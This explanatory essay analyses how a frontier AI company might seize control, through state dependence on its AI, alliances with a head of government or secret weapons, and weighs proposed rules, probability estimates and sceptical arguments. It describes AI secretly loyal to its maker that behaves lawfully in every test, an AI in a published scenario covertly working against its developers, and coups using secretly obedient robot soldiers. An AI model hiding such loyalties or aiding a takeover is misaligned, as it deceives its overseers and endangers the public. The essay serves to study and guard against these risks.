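All these powers depend on the government being able to do without the company. Cotra argued in June 2026 that this might stop being true. People already need AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers use AI to exploit them. She expects that they will later need it against fraud, propaganda and intelligent drones, and that every army will eventually depend on it.

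As long as several companies have similar AI, a government can use one company's systems to guard against another's. If one company pulled far ahead, only its own AI might be good enough for this, and police and soldiers would then rely on the company they were supposed to guard against. If the company had trained that AI to obey its chief executive, Cotra writes, it would be as though foreign double agents ran the government. A company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

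**Speed.** The company's lead would have to grow faster than the government could respond. In March the government had an easy alternative to Claude. Axios reported that within hours of the Pentagon's move against Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks. Switching suppliers takes longer, and the Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude. If a company's useful research output doubles once a year, it grows by about 40% in that time. If it doubles every month, it grows about 60-fold, and the replacement might be far out of date before it was fully installed. No company is known to be extending its lead that quickly.

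A company building weapons would have to hide them, or at least hide their purpose. A company that wanted the state to depend on it could sell its AI openly to every police force and army, and would need to keep secret only whose orders the AI would follow in a crisis. Testing might not reveal this, because an AI could obey its official users perfectly until its maker told it to stop.

A company that wanted to make its own weapons would need factories, materials and test sites, which take time to assemble and are easy for a government to notice. Hacking needs only computers, and OpenAI's agents got into government websites without anyone intending it. But even if a company disabled an army's networks, the remaining soldiers could still reach its data centres. If the company's AI already ran the army, the company would not need to build weapons, because the state would already have supplied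 them.

Dependence is therefore a more plausible route to control than a secret arsenal, but it is also easier to prevent. The government would have to connect one company's AI to its weapons, keep no adequate substitute and leave no people in a position to override it. It could refuse any of these steps, but each might look sensible to an official who feared that China would take it first. Keeping several companies evenly matched would help, but Cotra points out that a tighter race gives each of them less time to make its AI safe.

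### Joining the government instead of fighting it

A company that cannot defeat its government might ally with that government's leader. This would raise p, the chance of success, because soldiers and police would be on the company's side. It would also lower L, the loss from failure, because nobody would prosecute the company afterward. In return, the company would have to share power with the leader.

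Suppose a company acting alone would have a 5% chance of taking control, far below the 33% needed to make an attempt worthwhile. An alliance halves the value of control from 5 to 2.5 and cuts the loss from failure from 1 to 0.2. The threshold rises to 44% because control is worth less. But if the alliance also raises the chance of success to 60%, the attempt becomes worthwhile.

Each partner would have reason to distrust the other. The politician needs the company's AI, and the company needs the politician's legal authority and troops. The company could discard the politician if AI replaced the troops, and the politician could discard the company if the government had its own copy of the model and engineers who could run it. This commitment problem, described in the section on game theory, might prevent some alliances from forming. It would be a weaker obstacle where the two sides wanted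 different things, such as an executive who wanted freedom from regulation and a president who wanted to stay in office.

Companies and governments already work closely together for ordinary reasons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to carry out offensive hacking operations. The agency is part of the Pentagon, which was then trying to remove Claude from its systems. Görgen writes that Amodei dined alone with Trump on 27 September, two days after Anthropic lost in the appeals court. Neither report is evidence of a plot, but an alliance to take power might look very similar from outside in its early stages, since it too would consist of military contracts and private meetings.

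Anthropic's refusal in February counts against the idea that companies will give a government whatever it wants. But the government then punished Anthropic and signed with OpenAI, which says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A government could use the same powers to stop a company from seizing control or to force it to help a president seize control.

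### Rules that would change the calculation

Several proposals would take effect before a company tried to seize control. Most would lower p, the chance that the attempt succeeds. If they applied to every company, they would also lower D, the harm a company fears from a rival's victory, and so weaken its motive to act first.

| Proposal | How it changes the calculation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
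| Sell any model used internally (Cotra) | Lowers p and D, because others have AI as good as the company's | Dangerous models reach the public |
| 90 days on public sale before a model helps build its successor (Patel) | Lowers p and D, by keeping the private lead small | The same danger, plus slower research |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a model helps improve later ones (Amodei) | Lowers p and D slightly, by giving others time to respond | Slower research |
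| Evaluators inside each company (Amodei) | Lowers p and D, because outsiders may discover an attempt early | Trade secrets may leak |
| AI that obeys the law over its maker (Cotra) | Lowers p, because the AI would refuse to help | Whoever makes the law gains power |

### Making companies sell what they use

Cotra would require companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. Police, armies and competitors could then defend themselves with AI as good as the leading company's. The rule would need some limit on price, or a company could comply while charging more than anyone could pay. More seriously, customers usually reach a model through its developer's servers, so a company could cut them all off on the day it tried to seize control. The protection would be much stronger if the government had a copy on its own machines, though the government might misuse it.

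The rule's greatest drawback is that criminals and hostile states could buy the same model. Patel's version therefore allows safeguards. Companies could take time to train a model to be honest, add classifiers and monitors, and even have it refuse to help with frontier AI research. Anthropic could then use Mythos for its own research if it had put Fable, the version with more safeguards, on public sale. Fable came out on 9 June, so Anthropic would have had to wait until 7 September to use Mythos to build its successor.

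Patel argues that if the best models are too dangerous to release, as some people say, they are also too dangerous to build their own successors. He compares keeping them for internal use to deciding that a pit bull is not safe to take to the park and then leaving it at home with the baby. In his view, a company that cannot catch its model helping a customer make a bioweapon has no hope of catching a group of rogue agents corrupting the next model's training.

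That addresses the worry that a model will disobey, but not the worry that people will misuse it. A company can vet a few thousand employees, but a model sold to the public has to withstand every determined criminal who tries to trick it. A model might therefore be safe enough for research long before it is safe enough to sell. Patel's rule would still delay the research, and might tempt the company to release the model too early.

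The rule would also give the government new power over research. If the 90 days stopped running when officials ordered a model off the market, as they did with Fable 5, a president could freeze a disfavoured company's research by finding fault with its product. A workable law would have to say who could pause the 90 days and let a court review the decision.

### Waiting periods

Amodei's waiting period, which a qualified agency could lengthen, does not require a company to release its model. This avoids exposing the public to a dangerous model, but it does less to prevent the company from gaining power. The wait applies only to using the model for AI research, so the company could meanwhile use it for hacking, persuasion or weapons design.

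A waiting period would not delay AI progress by much either. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Research would continue with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the one being held back. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they do not confirm each other. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

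Critics find Anthropic's own 14-day version even weaker. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares it to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. But a few months could matter a lot to a government trying to keep up with a company. In 2026, officials went from an ultimatum to an order removing Claude from the Pentagon in only 10 days.

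### Evaluators and the power to block

A waiting period is useful only if somebody notices what the company is doing in the meantime. In his November essay, Amodei proposes that the law require every frontier company to have his embedded evaluators. Companies would also have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, which reviews miss if they happen only before release.

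Amodei would also let the government block both the sale and the internal use of a model, through a defined process that guards against secretive or arbitrary decisions. Lifland sees huge problems with this power because the science of measuring AI risk is too immature to settle disputes. He supports it anyway because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the public's interests against their own.

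Amodei's June proposal for such a law limited the blocking power to four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control of AI, and automated research that could speed up the others. These limits would make it harder for a president to punish a company for its politics. But a model secretly loyal to the company's chief executive might pass all four tests, since it would be under perfect control. To stop a company from seizing power, the law would have to cover hidden loyalty too.

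### AI that obeys the law

Cotra also proposes requiring companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that prevent a chief executive from secretly changing this. These requirements would restore some of the restraint that disappears when AI replaces employees.

A model trained only to obey the law is a weak safeguard against the people who make or interpret the law. Hegseth's demand in February covered all *lawful* uses, and such a model would have had no reason to refuse legal surveillance. Amodei argues that current civil-liberties law was not designed for an AI that could infer citizens' private thoughts from widely available information. He wants autonomous weapons to be subject to court orders and legislation as well as to senior officers, so that no single person's command is enough.

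Courts can also disagree for months, as they did over Anthropic. A model facing a disputed order would have to pick a side, refuse until a final ruling, or hand the decision to a person. Refusing is the safest choice if the order is to arrest members of Congress, but it might be disastrous if the order is to shoot down a missile. Developers would have to decide in advance how the model should handle such cases, and Cotra notes that an outside party would have to verify that they had trained it as promised. That party would need to see the training records as well as the finished model, because a model with a hidden loyalty could behave lawfully in every test.

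## Scenarios and estimates of how likely company control is

Few people have tried to estimate the chance that an AI company takes control. One detailed attempt is *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer for Forethought's newsletter. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and AI reliably does what the people in charge of it intend.

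Most of that risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and an elected leader teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes in which a company's leader acts without a head of government add up to only about 8%. The post says this figure is lower mainly because the company's own government could notice the threat growing and shut it down.

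The 8% excludes cases where company leaders share power with a president, so the chance that some company leader ends up among the rulers is higher. But the possibility that superintelligence never arrives, or that nobody learns to control it, lowers both figures.

| Chance that superintelligence arrives this century and obeys its controllers | Company leader without a head of government | All routes |
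|---|---|---|
| 100% (as the post assumes) | 8% | 23% |
| 75% | 6% | 17% |
| 50% | 4% | 12% |
| 25% | 2% | 6% |

The lower rows count only takeovers that meet both conditions. A company might also take control with weaker AI, or rule for a few years before losing control of its own systems.

### How judgement becomes a percentage

nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges for the results. A common way to build such a model is to split a route into steps and multiply their chances. Suppose there is a 40% chance that one company gets far enough ahead, a 40% chance that its leader would then want control, and a 50% chance that the leader would get past the government. Multiplying the three gives 8%. These inputs are invented, and many other sets would give the same answer.

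In a model like this, halving any input halves the result, so the most uncertain steps matter most. If the chance of a big enough lead could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, the result could be anywhere from 2% to 16%. Cotra considers the speed of AI progress decisive because it determines whether a lead of a few months is trivial or overwhelming. The government's chance of noticing in time is nearly as uncertain. The steps also affect one another, because a longer lead makes the government easier to evade, and a leader who sees an easy opportunity is more likely to want control.

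A company's leaders cannot infer their chance of success from an overall 8% chance of company control, because that figure also depends on how likely anyone is to try. It could reflect a 10% chance of an attempt that would succeed 80% of the time, or an 80% chance of an attempt that would succeed 10% of the time. The leaders in the opening section needed a 33% chance of success, so they should try only in the first case. The post's emphasis on the government suggests that attempts would often fail, though a government that can stop them would also discourage leaders from trying.

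### Routes open to a company

Researchers have described several ways a company could take power. Davidson discussed three of them in an interview with the Future of Life Institute: AI that secretly obeys a chief executive, a single project that gets far ahead of the others, and a company that comes to dominate the world economy.

| Route | Main obstacles |
|---|---|
| Governments and armies buy AI that secretly obeys the company's chief executive | An auditor or employee may expose it, and armies may use several suppliers |
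| The company keeps its best AI and uses it to develop weapons | Factories and tests take time, and the government can seize data centres |
| The company outgrows the rest of the economy | It must acquire most of the world's physical capital before rivals catch up or the state steps in |
| Executives decide policy from behind elected politicians | Rivals, officials or voters may refuse to go along |

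The last route comes from an 80,000 Hours interview with Rose Hadshar. In this scenario, elections continue, and whoever offers voters the best material benefits wins. People accept this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else reads and believes.

This is a problem for any forecast that relies on the government to stop a company. The executives might never do anything obviously illegal, so there would be no clear moment for the police to intervene, and the politicians who could act might owe their jobs to the company. But the arrangement would have to survive every election and every quarrel among the oligarchs, at least until they no longer needed voters.

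A violent takeover might need less force than expected. In AXRP's 2025 interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a small part of an army can take over a country. Soldiers don't want to fight one another and want to be on the winning side, so the plotters have to convince each soldier that all the others have already accepted the new regime. They might capture a radio station and announce victory, or gather the generals, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Even if most soldiers would prefer to resist, they may be too afraid to find out who else would.

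Davidson thinks plotters could seize power if 10% of robot soldiers secretly obeyed them and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A company would therefore not need to supply the whole army. The scenario also complicates the proposal that military AI should refuse disputed orders, because the plotters could succeed if the loyal majority merely stood aside.

A company's chief executive would still find it much harder than a president or a general to persuade soldiers that power had already changed hands. Davidson observes that mature democracies have resisted military coups well but are more vulnerable to elected leaders who remove the checks on their own power, as in Venezuela and Hungary. It might even be legal currently to program military robots to follow the head of state. Davidson's account fits the forecast that heads of government pose most of the risk.

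### The committee in *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research. Each generation of its AI is harder to supervise than the last, and one of them secretly works against its makers. The story has two endings. In the first, the company keeps racing and people lose control of the AI. In the second, the company slows down and builds AI it can trust, which leaves a small committee of company leaders and government officials in charge of superintelligence.

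The AI Futures Project later wrote that a chief executive seizing power "didn't quite happen" in either ending. But the committee in the second ending has the same technical ability as such an executive would, and differs mainly in having more members. It lets other people use the AI and lets elections continue. If it kept control permanently, this happier ending would probably count towards the 23%, since the committee has far fewer than 25 members.

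Dividing control among several people helps only if they are willing and able to stop one another. Suppose a committee has ten members, any six can direct the AI, and each has an independent 20% chance of wanting to take over. The chance that at least six want to is about 0.6%, compared with 20% for a lone executive. The committee offers much less protection if members choose their allies or if whoever runs the computers can ignore the vote.

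### Secrecy and the temptation to keep power

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, explained how decent people might end up in that position. He guessed that companies announced new frontier abilities about three to nine months after first achieving them, and predicted that they would try to hide AGI for longer because they would fear public backlash, competitors racing harder and the government shutting them down. These are understandable reasons, but secrecy would leave a few dozen people to judge whether the most powerful AI in the world was safe.

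Kokotajlo expects the company to tell the White House about the project. Even leaders who wanted to rule the world would have reason to tell the president, who might shut the project down after learning of it from a whistleblower. A president who already knew about it, and believed it had to stay out of Chinese hands, would see the whistleblower as a traitor. Kokotajlo therefore treats the government more as a likely partner than as an obstacle, which would shift much of the risk from the company taking control alone to the company and government taking it together.

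The group might at first intend to give up its power. But its members would probably have made reckless decisions along the way, and might fear a trial if someone else took over. They could then ask their AI how to avoid a trial.

Fear of prosecution for earlier safety decisions makes returning to ordinary business less attractive to a company's leaders. In the opening section's accounting, leaders who expected a payoff of 1 from peaceful selling needed a 33% chance of success to justify trying to seize control. If prosecution would reduce that payoff to 0, they need only 17%. If it would leave them as badly off as a failed attempt, any chance of success is enough. Promising not to prosecute them for those decisions would reduce the temptation, but it might also make them more careless beforehand.

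Kokotajlo used to think the best protection was for good people to build AGI first. He now thinks that even good people would be tempted to abuse such power. He wants companies to promise not to train AGI in secret and to publish their safety arguments and their internal models' test scores. He also wants them to let employees criticise those arguments freely and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. He admits that this would help some bad actors learn things sooner, but expects China's government to find out anyway. He notes that Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project while it was still hidden from Congress.

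One reader replied that publicity would not spread power, because whoever chose the AI's goals would still hold that power. The reader argued that if the developers told the president honestly what they had, the president would take it from them, by threats if necessary, and that if they tried to set up a democratic process, the government would take it over. The reader found the happier ending of *AI 2027* "incredibly fantastical."

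This is a strong objection to publicity after superintelligence exists. Publicity months earlier would at least give Congress, the courts and rival companies a chance to act while the AI was still too weak to overrule them. How much they could do in those months depends on how quickly the AI improves.

### Why sceptics expect less

*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) argues that seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety think. The paper is about AI that acts against everyone's orders, but a company would face many of the same obstacles. An AI would have to take over existing weapons, build its own, or persuade commanders not to fight. No single obstacle is insurmountable, but the worst outcomes are improbable because so many things would have to go right.

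Taking over existing weapons would be hard because most of them do not depend on AI. The US military has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate its equipment, and most of it is not connected to the internet. Steckler once commanded a unit with about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones and other equipment, and writes that AI agents could have disabled almost none of that equipment even if they controlled the whole internet and power grid.

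Armies also change slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the US nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. If the armed forces take decades to automate, a company cannot soon gain control of them by selling them disloyal robots. A company allied with a president would have less trouble, because soldiers already take orders from the president.

On balance, slow adoption makes company control less likely, provided officials notice the threat before a company has built enough weapons to resist them. But it could leave an army with poor defences against the company's new weapons.

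Steckler's argument from many obstacles is strongest if the obstacles are independent. If five independent steps each have a 50% chance of success, all five will succeed only about 3% of the time. But one very capable AI might make every step easier. Suppose there is a 30% chance of AI so capable that each step succeeds 90% of the time, and that otherwise each succeeds 33% of the time. Each step still has about a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all five succeed rises to about 18%. Sceptics and believers could therefore agree on the odds of each step and still reach very different estimates of the chance that all five succeed.

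Several companies may also have similar AI, which is another reason to doubt that one could take control. The Brussels think tank CFG built its scenarios around whether automated research makes AI improve rapidly and whether one developer dominates or many compete. It also describes open-weight models as a way to prevent concentrated power, though one that requires strong defences against misuse. If progress is gradual and many suppliers compete, a company that tries to dictate terms will mostly lose customers.

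Suppose a company would have a 30% chance of taking control if AI progress were rapid and one developer dominated, and a 1% chance otherwise. Someone who thinks those conditions have a 5% chance of occurring should estimate the total chance of company control at about 2%, while someone who thinks they have a 50% chance should estimate it at about 16%. These two people might agree completely about what companies and governments would do in each case. Evidence about whether leads are widening would do more to settle their disagreement than another coup scenario would.

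### How much the agreement is worth

Davidson, Kokotajlo and nonplus all take seriously the idea that a few people could use obedient AI to rule everyone else, and they give heads of government a large part in it. They did not reach this view independently. Davidson and Hadshar both work at Forethought, whose newsletter carried the November estimates. Hadshar also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile on concentrated power, and has thanked Kokotajlo for comments on her work. Perhaps only a dozen people study the subject full time, and most of them assume that superintelligence may come soon and that AI could dramatically speed up its own development.

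If five forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8, their average is about as informative as that of 1.2 independent forecasters. Published estimates are probably too high as a group, because people who think a corporate takeover is absurd rarely calculate its probability. Still, the researchers may be right despite their closeness, and they disagree about important matters. For example, Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result of secret training is AI that its makers wrongly believe they control, a case that the 23% figure excludes.

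There are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate how often companies take over, and estimates based on other history depend on which cases one counts. Elected leaders have dismantled several modern democracies, but no large company has conquered one. The East India Company conquered provinces, but far from home and with legal powers that no AI company has. A forecaster's estimate may depend more on how much they think AI changes these comparisons than on the history itself.

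Scenarios can still show which events would have to happen, and in what order. CFG says its scenarios are meant to clarify how assumptions lead to different outcomes, not to predict a single outcome. A vivid scenario can mislead because each added detail makes it feel more real but less likely to happen exactly as described. Assigning a probability to each step helps correct for this and shows which obstacle lowers the overall probability most.

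It also lets forecasters say in advance what would change their minds. In the invented three-step model above, if the government relied on one company's AI, the leader's chance of getting past the government might rise from 50% to 75%, and the overall chance from 8% to 12%. If the government instead kept several suppliers and people who could override the suppliers' systems, the leader's chance at that step might fall to 10%, and the overall chance to under 2%.
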